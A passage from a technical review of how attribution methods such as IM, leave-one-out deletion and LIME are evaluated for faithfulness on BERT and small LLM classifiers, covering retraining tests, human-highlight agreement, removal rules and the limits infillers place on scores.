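Some researchers have tried to make the test less similar to the method it evaluates. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which scores features by setting them to zero, should in theory be unbeatable on deletion tests that measure the change in probability, so it counts how often the predicted label flips instead. This may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage, because the word whose removal lowers the probability most need not be the one whose removal flips the label. However, the test still relies on a particular way of removing words.

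### Retraining the classifier on the altered texts

A different remedy is to train the classifier on texts that already have the words missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* as ROAR, short for remove and retrain. To show why retraining was needed, they removed 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A classifier trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information was still there, and the first classifier had failed mainly because it had not been trained on altered photographs.

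Pham and colleagues applied ROAR to SST-2. They scored every word in the training and validation reviews, removed the top 10, 20 or 30 per cent from each review, and trained five new classifiers on each altered training set. One version of the test deleted the words, and another replaced them using BERT. Lower accuracy on the altered validation set means the scoring method identified more informative words. Accuracy on intact reviews was 92.62 per cent.

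| Accuracy after retraining, per cent (lower is better) | Deletion | IM | Random words | p-value, deletion against IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent deleted | 74.59 | 76.22 | 89.22 | 0.037 |
| 20 per cent deleted | 68.94 | 70.07 | 87.75 | 0.174 |
| 30 per cent deleted | 67.89 | 66.54 | 85.62 | 0.197 |
| 10 per cent replaced | 76.79 | 77.36 | 89.38 | 0.267 |
| 20 per cent replaced | 71.95 | 71.56 | 88.23 | 0.631 |
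| 30 per cent replaced | 67.62 | 67.68 | 85.21 | 0.925 |

Deletion was ahead in four of the six comparisons and IM in two, but only the first difference was statistically significant, which is weak evidence for deletion. If there were no real difference, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26 per cent of the time. The usual correction for six tests would require a p-value below 0.0083. The significant result also comes from the version that deletes words, and the matching gap in the version that uses BERT's replacements was only 0.57 points.

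The table gives much stronger support to the more modest conclusion that the two methods perform about equally well. Both brought accuracy 12 to 19 points below the level for random words, and they never differed by more than 1.7 points. IM takes far more computation, so a near tie is already a reason not to use it. However, the experiment covers only one dataset, and the five training runs measure how much the retrained classifiers vary, not whether the result would hold for scores from a different original classifier.

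Like counterfactual training, ROAR replaces the explained model with a different one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes the procedure as evaluating new parameters instead of the original ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too.

That argument is weaker when accuracy does not fall. If a sentiment classifier relies on commas, a faithful attribution gives them high scores, but a new classifier trained without commas could do just as well using the adjectives. The faithful attribution would then count as a failure under ROAR. Redundant words, such as the two adjectives in "a great, great film", cause a similar problem because the label is still easy to predict after one is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend removing different shares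 of the input, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone.

The pattern of removals can also reveal the label. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) credit this objection to Yao Rong and colleagues. For example, an attribution method might remove the words in a film review that support the correct label and leave those that oppose it. The new classifier could then learn that a leftover "dull" tends to mean a favourable review. Its accuracy would stay high, so the attribution method would look worse than it is.

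Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune one classifier on randomly masked inputs and use it to test every attribution method. In the test, they never remove a larger share of the input than they masked during fine-tuning. This prevents the leak and avoids training a new classifier for each method, but they are still testing on a modified model.

### Agreement with people's highlights

Pham and colleagues also compared the attributions with words that people had marked as important. They ignored negative scores, since people mark only the evidence for a label, and counted a word as highlighted if its score passed the threshold that worked best for each method. As the human markings, they used phrases with a clear positive or negative rating for SST-2, and words that at least two or at least three annotators had marked for e-SNLI.

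Precision is the share of a method's highlighted words that people also marked, and recall is the share of the words people marked that the method also highlighted. F1 combines the two. Overlap is the number of words that both the method and people marked, divided by the number that either marked.

| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IM | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.519 | 0.238 |
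| SST | Deletion | 0.476 | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.276 |
| e-SNLI, two annotators | IM | 0.460 | 0.609 | 0.524 | 0.332 |
| e-SNLI, two annotators | Deletion | 0.487 | 0.616 | 0.544 | 0.342 |
| e-SNLI, three annotators | IM | 0.381 | 0.570 | 0.457 | 0.281 |
| e-SNLI, three annotators | Deletion | 0.469 | 0.588 | 0.521 | 0.341 |
| MultiRC | IM | 0.178 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| MultiRC | Deletion | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.232 | 0.089 |

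Deletion does better than IM on every measure except precision on SST, where IM leads by 0.037. IM highlighted 30 per cent of the words in the SST reviews and deletion highlighted 40 per cent, so IM found fewer of the words that people marked, but a larger share of the words it highlighted were correct.

The largest gap, on MultiRC, is the least informative because deletion's fourfold lead in recall mostly reflects how many words it highlighted. Random highlighting would have a recall equal to the share of words it highlights. Deletion highlighted about 27 per cent of the tokens and had a recall of 0.288, while IM highlighted about 6 per cent and had a recall of 0.063, so both were close to chance. Their precision was also close to chance, since people marked about 16 per cent of the tokens and neither method did much better than 0.16. The annotators had marked whole sentences, which Pham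 and colleagues converted to words, so even a good word-level attribution would match poorly.

The best evidence for deletion comes from the e-SNLI words that three annotators agreed on. Deletion highlighted 10 per cent of words and IM highlighted 14 per cent, but deletion still found slightly more of the words that people had marked.

Even this result measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Ju and colleagues, for example, trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about passages, then blanked out the questions. The model still gave the same answer for 64 per cent of the test examples. Almost anyone would mark words in the question as important, but a faithful attribution for this model would often give them little weight.

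Pham and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that a classifier that predicts human labels well should rely on the words that people consider indicative. This is more plausible for e-SNLI, where the classifier was right 91 per cent of the time, than for MultiRC. But a classifier can be accurate by using shortcuts, so agreement with people cannot show that either method is better.

### How much damage one missing word does

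If real replacement words make the classifier's input more natural, why did they not produce better scores? Pham and colleagues offer two explanations. One concerns words that BERT can easily guess, which get scores near zero from IM even after the classifier's last layer has random weights. The other is that deleting a single word does so little harm that there is hardly anything to repair. To check this, they removed one token at a time and measured how far the classifiers' accuracy fell:

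| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |

Replacing the removed words with BERT's predictions, rather than deleting them, reduced the loss by 1.32 points on SST, 0.86 on MultiRC and almost nothing on e-SNLI. Part of the loss under deletion is legitimate. For example, deleting "not" from "not great" removes information the classifier needs, and no replacement should restore it. Unfamiliar input can therefore account for only part of these small losses.

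This fits the kind of text that deletion produces. Most of the examples that motivated marginalization involve placeholders or a missing word that breaks the grammar, but many deletions leave grammatical text with no placeholder. For example, deleting the second comma from "It's also, clearly, great fun." leaves "It's also, clearly great fun.", which is ordinary English. These SST-2 classifiers were also trained on phrases as well as whole sentences, so their training data included many fragments.

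However, accuracy is too coarse to rule out the distortion that Kim and colleagues described. An attribution depends on changes in the output, and most of these changes do not alter the predicted label. Replacing that comma with padding gave it a score of 2.5 bits but left the review firmly in the favourable class, so accuracy would not change. A better check would take words with no bearing on the label and compare how far the output moves when they are deleted with how far it moves when they are replaced. The accuracy figures make it unlikely that deletion misidentifies the most important words only because the resulting input is unfamiliar to the model, but they do not measure how much of a small score is noise.

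They also apply only to removing one word. LIME hides about half the words at a time, which disrupts the text much more and leaves the infiller more words to fill in.

### Testing under two removal rules

All of these experiments used BERT classifiers. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) studied how the removal rule affects the evaluation of large language models. It tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News). Its attributions came from attention weights and gradients, not from IM or leave-one-out deletion, so none of the attribution methods it tested had the built-in advantage that deletion has on a deletion test.

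ICE evaluates an attribution in four steps:

1. Keep the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Delete the other tokens, or replace them with tokens from other examples in the dataset. The second rule, retrieval infill, excludes words on a list of obvious clues to the label.
3. Calculate how much of the original prediction remains, on a scale where 1 is the output for the full text and 0 is the output for an empty text.
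4. Repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens, and report the share of them that the attribution beats. This is its win rate.

In the worked example, the model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for the positive class and an empty text a score of 0.50. The attribution picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so the two words retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79 per cent of the prediction. With retrieved tokens, the input is "gorgeous a seductive an". The score is then 0.61, and the two words retain 39 per cent. The win rate falls from 92 to 68 per cent, and the verdict changes from strongly to weakly faithful.

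A win rate of 50 per cent is what random highlighting would achieve. Basu and Chakraborty count anything above 55 per cent as positive evidence. These are some of their results for attention weights:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion (per cent) | Win rate with retrieved tokens (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3 | 77.5 |
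| Qwen 2.5, short reviews | 68.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7 | 42.7 |

Switching between marginalization and deletion moved the win rate across 55 per cent in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. Most of the changes were small. On the three tasks with short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of cases, and the median gap between the rules was 1.7 points. The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs was an exception, and Qwen 2.5 had no gap on the same task.

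The result often reversed on long reviews, where retrieved tokens gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review badly degrades the input, whereas retrieved tokens preserve its length. Long reviews also keep more of their original text. When a fifth of the tokens survive, a 20-token review keeps four and a 500-token review keeps 100, which may contain enough praise or criticism for the model to answer correctly even with retrieved tokens filling the gaps.

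The removal rule can also change which attribution method scores higher, as it did for IM and deletion. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention had a slightly higher win rate than gradients under deletion, at 86.4 per cent against 83.7. With retrieved tokens, the win rate for gradients barely changed, at 83.4 per cent, while the rate for attention fell below chance.

The random sets are the most useful addition to earlier tests. An attribution can have a high comprehensiveness score because removing any large part of the input damages the output. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50 per cent. In one review, the gradients ranked "a" highest and ignored "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". A score without a random baseline could have hidden such failures. Pham and colleagues included random words in ROAR, but not in their deletion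 tests, so it is unclear how much better than chance IM was when it came last.

Replacing words with retrieved tokens is crude, though, because it ignores context. Basu and Chakraborty present the rule as an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". The rule resembles the word-frequency infiller that produced misleading attributions for Kim and colleagues. The gap between the two rules therefore shows that the choice matters, but not what effect fluent replacements would have.

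*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a further problem for any such test on large language models. A model may answer from what it learned in training instead of the supplied text, in which case removing words changes little. Its answers may also be affected by unnatural wording or hidden patterns in synthetic text.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results under at least two removal rules and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. By that standard, the deletion tests don't settle whether IM or deletion is better, since each method scores higher under its own rule. The case for deletion then rests on three other points: it needs less computation, the two methods nearly tie after retraining, and the comparison with human highlights on e-SNLI favors it.

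## Why words that BERT can guess receive little credit

One e-SNLI example in Pham and colleagues' paper pairs the premise "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with the hypothesis "A group of people prepare cars for racing." The label is contradiction. Human annotators marked "hot" and "air" as important, but IM gives both words scores near zero. When "hot" is masked, BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so IM compares the original text almost entirely with itself.

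### Two factors in every score

Write f for the classifier's output on the original text and p for the probability that the infiller gives the original word. Write g for the average output over all the other candidates, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. The average that IM and OLM subtract is then pf + (1 − p)g, and on the scale of plain probabilities the score is

attribution = f − pf − (1 − p)g = (1 − p)(f − g)

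The first factor, 1 − p, depends only on BERT. The second, f − g, measures how differently the classifier responds to the alternatives. Since f − g cannot exceed 1, the attribution cannot exceed 1 − p, whatever the classifier does. BERT gives "air" a probability of 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628, so their attributions cannot exceed 0.012 and 0.037. The limit for "hot" is 0.0003.

A score near zero can come from either factor. BERT's second choice, "compressed air balloons", contradicts a hypothesis about cars as well as "hot air balloons" does. A classifier that handled this pair sensibly would give nearly the same output for both, so "hot" might deserve its low score. "Balloons" deserves more credit, but most of the remaining probability, 0.028 out of 0.037, goes to the singular "balloon". If the singular leaves the output unchanged, the limit for "balloons" drops to 0.009.

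An example in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* allows a rough estimate of both factors. The classifier gives the review "good film , but very glum ." a 0.98 probability of being favourable, and deleting "good" lowers this to nearly zero. BERT drew "good" again in 34 of 100 samples. The classifier's average output for the other replacements listed, such as "nice", "great" and "bad", is 0.54. If the unlisted ones are similar, f − g is 0.44 and the OLM score is 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.29. This is lower than the deletion score mostly because many of the alternatives are also words of praise, and partly because BERT often guesses "good". For the full stop, BERT drew a full stop all 100 times, so its score from those samples would be zero with any classifier.

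### The limit in log odds

Pham and colleagues put the limit at 0.19, because the correct guesses on e-SNLI have an average probability of about 0.81. That figure holds for differences of probability, but their formula for IM, like that of Kim and colleagues, uses log odds. The largest possible log-odds score occurs when every alternative brings the output down to zero, which makes the average pf:

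highest score = log₂[(1 − pf) / (p(1 − f))] = log₂[1 + (1 − p) / (p(1 − f))]

The second form shows that BERT's uncertainty about the word, 1 − p, matters only relative to the classifier's uncertainty about the class, 1 − f. If the classifier is much more certain of the class than BERT is of the word, the word can receive a high score.

| Output for the original text (f) | Highest score if p = 0.81 (bits) | Highest score if p = 0.9997 (bits) |
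|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 7.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.9999 | 11.20 | 2.00 |

With p at 0.81 and f at 0.999, the average can fall no lower than 0.809. That is a drop of 0.19 in probability, but it lowers the log odds from 9.96 bits to 2.08. Negative scores are much more limited. The lowest possible score here is −0.3 bits, because the output is already so close to 1 that no replacement can raise it much.

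Fine-tuned classifiers are often this certain. For the review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis.", the classifier's output was 0.9994, and "solid" scored about 6 bits. It could have reached that score even if BERT had given "solid" a probability of 0.95. "Crisis", which should be easy to guess after "midlife", scored 1.3 bits, and could have done so even at a probability of 0.999. So IM in log odds doesn't always give guessable words scores near zero. In "hot air balloons", "hot" could have scored up to 2 bits if the classifier's output was 0.9999.

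The scale of the published results is unclear. Pham and colleagues define attributions as lying between −1 and 1, and their colour maps use that range, but the scores printed for five reviews in their appendix go as high as 11.7. They describe no conversion between the two scales. The ten-candidate scores in those five reviews have an average absolute value of about 1.7, whereas the reported average for SST is 0.17. Five reviews are a small sample, but a tenfold gap suggests that the averages use either rescaled scores or plain differences of probability. The 0.19 limit follows directly only if they use plain differences. With rescaled scores, a guessable word could still score 1, for example if each score were divided by the largest in its sentence.

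### How often BERT restores the original word

To find out how common such words are, Pham and colleagues masked one word at a time and checked BERT's most likely replacement:

| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top guess is the original word, all tokens (per cent) | 48.94 | 59.43 | 64.78 |
| Top guess is the original word, tokens that people highlighted (per cent) | 41.25 | 42.74 | 68.55 |
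| Average probability of a correct top guess | 0.8229 | 0.8146 | 0.8556 |

They attribute the rise from SST to MultiRC to MultiRC's longer texts, since more context makes a word easier to guess. Longer texts also repeat phrases. In a MultiRC passage on fossils that repeatedly mentions "life on Earth", BERT gave both "life" and "earth" a probability above 0.99.

The limit of 0.19 is for a typical word that BERT guesses correctly. When BERT's top guess is a different word, the original word has a probability of at most one half, so its limit is at least 0.5. This is the case for 51 per cent of all tokens on SST and 57 per cent of the highlighted tokens on e-SNLI. Most of the words people consider important on those two datasets can therefore still receive high scores. MultiRC is the exception, but its highlights were originally whole sentences and include many words that carry no evidence.

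Some important words are still easy to guess, sometimes for the same reason they are important. One e-SNLI pair has the premise "The two farmers are working on a piece of John Deere equipment." and the hypothesis "John Deere equipment is being worked on by two farmers". The label is entailment, and the shared words are much of the evidence for it. BERT gave "equipment" a probability of 0.9877, presumably helped by the copy in the other sentence. Fixed phrases in film reviews have a similar effect. Where one critic complains that a director "spends too much time wallowing" in a character's angst, BERT gave "much" 0.9987 and "time" 0.9976.

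The high rate of correct guesses also affects the accuracy test, in which replacing a token using BERT lowered accuracy on SST by 2.20 points and deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.52. In 49 per cent of cases the replacement was the original word, so the text did not change and accuracy could not fall. The whole loss comes from the other 51 per cent, where it averages 4.3 points. On e-SNLI the same calculation turns a loss of 4.86 points into about 12. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for deletion, because the words that BERT fails to guess probably carry more information than the rest. Still, part of the apparent benefit of natural replacements comes from cases where the word stayed the same.

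Pham and colleagues link BERT's correct guesses to small scores, and small scores to the low share of human-marked words that IM finds. MultiRC fits this account, since scores there had an average size of 0.02 for IM and 0.09 for deletion. The gap was smaller on SST, where IM averaged 0.17 and deletion 0.22. On e-SNLI both methods averaged 0.15, although BERT guessed 59 per cent of the tokens correctly. Being easy to guess must lower the scores of some words on every dataset, but it does not always make IM's scores smaller than deletion's overall.

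### Randomizing the classifier's last layer

If the infiller determines a score, changing the classifier should have little effect on it. Pham and colleagues tested this with a sanity check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. For three SST-2 classifiers and three e-SNLI classifiers, they replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, which destroys what that layer learned about the task, and compared the scores before and after.

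| After randomizing the last layer | Deletion | IM |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that changed sign, SST-2 (per cent) | 71.41 | 62.27 |
| Scores that changed sign, e-SNLI (per cent) | 56.07 | 49.57 |
| Average change in score, SST-2 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Average change in score, e-SNLI | 0.26 | 0.16 |

IM changed less on all four measures, which Pham and colleagues count against it. About half or more of its scores still changed sign, so the results rule out that IM ignores the classifier entirely, but they are weaker evidence that deletion is more faithful.

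The limit on guessable words cannot explain the difference in sign changes. The factor 1 − p is never negative, so the sign of a score depends only on whether f is above or below g. A word with p at 0.99 changes sign as readily as one with p at 0.10, provided that tiny scores aren't rounded to zero. Something else must account for the nine-point gap between the averages on SST-2. The published standard deviations are about 17 points for both methods.

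More sign changes are not always better, either. If the new last layer were the exact negative of the old one, every prediction on a two-class task would switch and every score would change sign, although the classifier would respond to the same words as before. If the new signs were unrelated to the old ones, and positive and negative scores were equally common, about half would change. A rate of 71 per cent therefore isn't clearly better than 62. With only three random layers per task, the rate may depend on the directions of those layers' weights.

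The average change is relevant to the limit, but it also depends on the size of the scores. Halving every score would halve the change without making the method less sensitive to the classifier. On SST, IM's scores were smaller, which may explain part of the difference in average change between the two methods. On e-SNLI, the two methods' scores had the same average size, so IM's smaller change is better evidence that it responds less to the classifier.

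The test also can't identify which scores are right for the intact classifier, since random numbers drawn afresh each time would pass it. The IM score for "hot" stayed near zero through three randomizations, but the algebra already shows that no classifier could have moved it by more than 0.0006 on the probability scale.

### The same pronoun in two sentences

The dependence on the infiller matters most when someone uses attributions to check a classifier for bias. In a constructed example, a classifier reads job references and outputs the probability that a candidate is suitable for promotion. It gives 0.80 when the reference contains "he" and 0.40 when it contains "she", regardless of the occupation. The infiller assigns probability only to these two words.

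| Sentence | Infiller's probability for "she" | Average output | Score of "she" | Score of "he" in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse said ___ was ready to lead." | 0.95 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| "The engineer said ___ was ready to lead." | 0.10 | 0.76 | −0.36 | 0.04 |

In the first sentence, the average is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.42, so "she" scores 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02. In the second, the average is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.76, so "she" scores −0.36. The classifier depends on the pronoun equally in both sentences, but the scores differ by a factor of 18 because the infiller associates nurses with women and engineers with men. An auditor who took the scores as facts about the classifier would conclude that it penalizes women engineers heavily and women nurses hardly at all.

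Log odds do not help here, because the classifier isn't close to certainty. The two scores for "she" become −0.12 and −2.25 bits. OLM-S, which measures how much the output varies over the candidates, gives 0.09 and 0.12. These scores are closer together, but both are far below the difference of 0.40 that the pronoun makes.

Averaging over many references would hide the bias further. If real references used the pronouns as often as the infiller predicts, 95 per cent of those for nurses would contain "she", which would score −0.02, and the rest would contain "he", which would score 0.38. The average size of the pronoun's score would be 0.04 for nurses and 0.07 for engineers. The stronger the stereotype in the infiller and the texts, the less the classifier seems to rely on gender. Swapping "she" for "he" and rerunning the classifier requires no infiller and would show a difference of 0.40 every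 time.

### Information added and words used

The thesis on OLM defends giving low scores to guessable words. It interprets removing a word as removing the information that the word provides, so OLM measures how much information the word adds for the classifier. When the language model predicts the original word with very high probability, the context already supplies that information and the word adds a negligible amount. Harbecke and Alt likewise describe the score as the value of the information that a unit of text adds.

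Information theory makes this defence precise. The information in an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a reader who expects "hot" with probability 0.9997 learns only 0.0004 bits from seeing it. The average output m can never be lower than pf, so f/m is at most 1/p, and therefore

log₂(f/m) ≤ −log₂ p

If a word's effect on the prediction is measured as the log of a ratio of probabilities, a positive effect cannot exceed the information in the word. This limit does not depend on how certain the classifier is. Certainty does matter for IM's log odds, which also reflect changes in 1 − f. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores prompt tokens with this kind of log ratio, so predictable words get low scores in text generation too.

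On this reading, the scores in the pronoun example correctly measure how far each word moves the classifier's output from what was expected without it. Someone who has read "The nurse said" and shares the infiller's expectations already assumes a woman, so the classifier's expected output is 0.42 before "she" appears, and the pronoun changes it little. But the auditor wants to know whether the classifier uses the pronoun, and a score of −0.02 does not show that.

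Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for any text that contains "hot" and 0.1 otherwise. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff," deleting "hot" lowers the output by 0.8. Its OLM score is only 0.0003 × 0.8 = 0.00024, and its IM score is 0.004 bits. All the other words score essentially zero, because replacing them leaves "hot" in place. The scores would suggest that no word in the sentence matters, although the output depends entirely on "hot".

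Researchers who work with tables of numbers have argued over the same distinction. Much of that debate concerns Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every possible order of revealing the features to the model. The values of the hidden features can come from a distribution that depends on the known features, as IM's replacements do, or from one that ignores them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues call these the observational and interventional approaches in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose.

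In one of their examples, a linear model predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index is not an input, but the observational Shapley values still give it credit because it correlates with features that are. IM avoids this error because it changes one word while all the others stay in place, so a word that the classifier ignores scores exactly zero. IM can only err in the opposite direction, by giving almost no credit to a word that the classifier does use.

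Chen and colleagues illustrate the two purposes with examples from lending and biology. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should follow the bank's model. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change produced by setting a feature to its average, but that change is also what the applicant wants to know about. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any one model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because it shared credit among correlated genes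 instead of favouring the few kept in the model.

Later work makes much the same distinction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the approach that ignores correlations as useful for debugging, because it can show whether a model depends on weight or on body mass index. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) assigns that approach to explaining a model and the one that accounts for correlations to exploring relationships in data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) by default uses replacements that ignore the context, and notes that conditional replacement preserves the relationships between features but changes the question being answered.

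By these standards, checking a classifier's use of pronouns resembles the loan case, while IM's conditional replacements suit the other case. This mismatch also weakens Pham and colleagues' claim that filling the gap with BERT gives the closest available estimate of the causal effect of removing a word. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that intervening on a model's inputs calls for averages that ignore correlations between those inputs. It warns against trying to "improve" Shapley-based scores with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

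That warning also applies to better infillers. Kim and colleagues expected attributions to improve with the language model, and fine-tuning BERT on reviews did lower the scores of "film" and "movie". But a better infiller generally gives the original word a higher probability, which lowers the maximum score the word can receive. An infiller that guessed every word correctly and with certainty would give every word a score of zero, for every classifier.

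The advice for tables is hard to apply to text, however, because words drawn without regard to context rarely fit the sentence. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* acknowledges a milder form of this problem in tables, where drawing values this way produces some physically impossible combinations and the model has to extrapolate.

### Leaving the original word out

One could remove the factor 1 − p, which causes the problem, by averaging over only the other candidates. The score would then be f − g. In the pronoun example, "she" would score −0.40 in both sentences, which is the answer the auditor needs. The replacement text would also be natural. The infiller assigns a low probability to "he" in "The nurse said he was ready to lead", but the sentence is correct English.

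Pham and colleagues consider and reject this remedy. When BERT is almost certain of a word, the other candidates together have a probability close to zero, so averaging over them would feed the classifier the kind of implausible text that marginalization was supposed to avoid. For "hot", the other candidates have a combined probability of 0.0003. After rescaling, "compressed" would have about a third of the weight, and the rest would go to words that each had a probability below 0.00005. Rescaling multiplies these probabilities, and any errors in them, by more than 3,000.

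An improbable word isn't always unnatural, so whether the result is harmful depends on the gap. In the sentence "A man is giving a presentation in front of a large crowd," BERT gives "front" a probability that rounds to 1.0000, and its next choices are "view" and "presence". "In view of a large crowd" is good English. BERT gives "of" a probability of 0.9999, but its next choices there are "to" and "with", and "in front with a large crowd" is the kind of broken phrase that deletion produces. The probability p is nearly the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to tell when excluding the original word is safe.

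Exclusion also leaves near-copies of the word in the average. Without "balloons", the singular "balloon" would have about three quarters of the weight in "hot air ___". The score would still be low, even if the classifier relied heavily on the sentence being about balloons. Also removing inflected forms and synonyms would require a rule for which words count as different, and the score would depend on that rule. Any such exclusion also makes the replacements depend on the removed word, which violates the condition Covert and colleagues set.

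Pham and colleagues suggest removing whole phrases as another possible fix. In the review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793 and "stone" 0.9760, largely because each word makes the other easy to guess. Removing both at once would leave "a good ___ ___ for director Sprecher", which many phrases could complete. The formula for the limit stays the same, but p becomes the probability of the whole phrase, which should be much lower. This only helps when the clue is inside the phrase, so BERT could still guess "she" after "nurse" unless the occupation is removed too.

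## Filling in many words at once

Deleting one word usually leaves readable text, so replacing it with a natural word improves the text little. LIME damages the text far more because it hides about half of the words at a time. For example, the review "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis." might become "solid of male crisis". Replacements from a language model should therefore help with LIME, if they help at all.

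### How LIME turns deletions into scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single predictions with a model simple enough for people to read. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out exactly what the standard software does with a text of d distinct words:

1. Pick how many words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, then pick that many words at random.
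2. Delete them and run the explained model on the rest.
3. Give the sample a weight, which is lower the more words are missing.
4. After 5,000 samples, fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present: output ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d. Here z_j is 1 if word j is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient b_j is the word's attribution.

With the default settings, a sample missing a fraction t of its words has a weight of exp(−8(1 − √(1−t))²). The weight is 0.98 when a tenth of the words are missing, 0.50 when half are missing and 0.02 when nine tenths are missing. On average, samples are missing just over half their words, but the weighted average is about 30 per cent.

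Hiding many words at once is useful because some words can substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb" and 0 otherwise, and the review contains both. Leave-one-out deletion gives each word a score of zero, because the other one keeps the output at 1. LIME also creates samples in which both are missing. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each of the two words a score of about 0.5 in a long review if all samples count equally. If the classifier checks for only one word, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word zero.

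The scores also depend on settings that nobody has a principled way to choose. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the score for "came" changes from negative to positive as samples with many words removed get more weight. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite giving different results on repeated runs.

By default, LIME removes every copy of a word together, so both copies of "great" in "a great, great film" share one score. The *lime package* documentation advises turning this setting off if the classifier uses word order, as BERT does. LIME then scores each position separately and replaces each removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ", which is another form of fixed-token replacement.

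### BERT's first guess in every gap

Pham and colleagues found that LIME's deletions lowered their BERT classifiers' accuracy by 16.38 points on SST and 25.74 on e-SNLI, compared with 3.52 and 4.92 for deleting a single token. On MultiRC, accuracy fell by 17.85 points to about 51 per cent on yes-or-no questions. Much of this loss is to be expected, since half the evidence is gone. Pham and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same texts after BERT has filled the gaps, which would have shown how much of the loss came from broken language.

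Their version of LIME fills each gap with BERT's most likely word and leaves the remaining steps alone. They used 1,000 samples per text. They also tried a BERT that had received further training on film reviews, and tested all three versions with ROAR, which retrains the classifier after removing the highest-scored words:

| Accuracy after retraining, per cent (lower is better) | LIME | LIME with BERT | LIME with fine-tuned BERT |
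|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent deleted | 75.51 | 73.99 | 74.15 |
| 20 per cent deleted | 75.30 | 72.22 | 70.85 |
| 30 per cent deleted | 77.45 | 70.82 | 70.48 |
| 10 per cent replaced | 78.14 | 74.13 | 76.19 |
| 20 per cent replaced | 73.44 | 70.44 | 69.77 |
| 30 per cent replaced | 70.57 | 70.48 | 67.61 |

LIME with BERT did better than plain LIME in all six comparisons, and in three more where the fine-tuned BERT supplied the test's replacements. Judging by the spread across the five retrained classifiers, eight of the nine gaps are too large to be due to chance. This is much stronger evidence for natural replacements than the IM results were against deletion.

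The largest gap, 6.63 points with 30 per cent of the words deleted, is the most doubtful. At that level, plain LIME's accuracy rose from 75.30 to 77.45, so the reviews became easier to classify after more of their supposedly important words were deleted. One explanation is the leak that critics of ROAR describe, in which the choice of deleted words reveals the label. When BERT replaced the same share of words instead, the gap was only 0.09 points.

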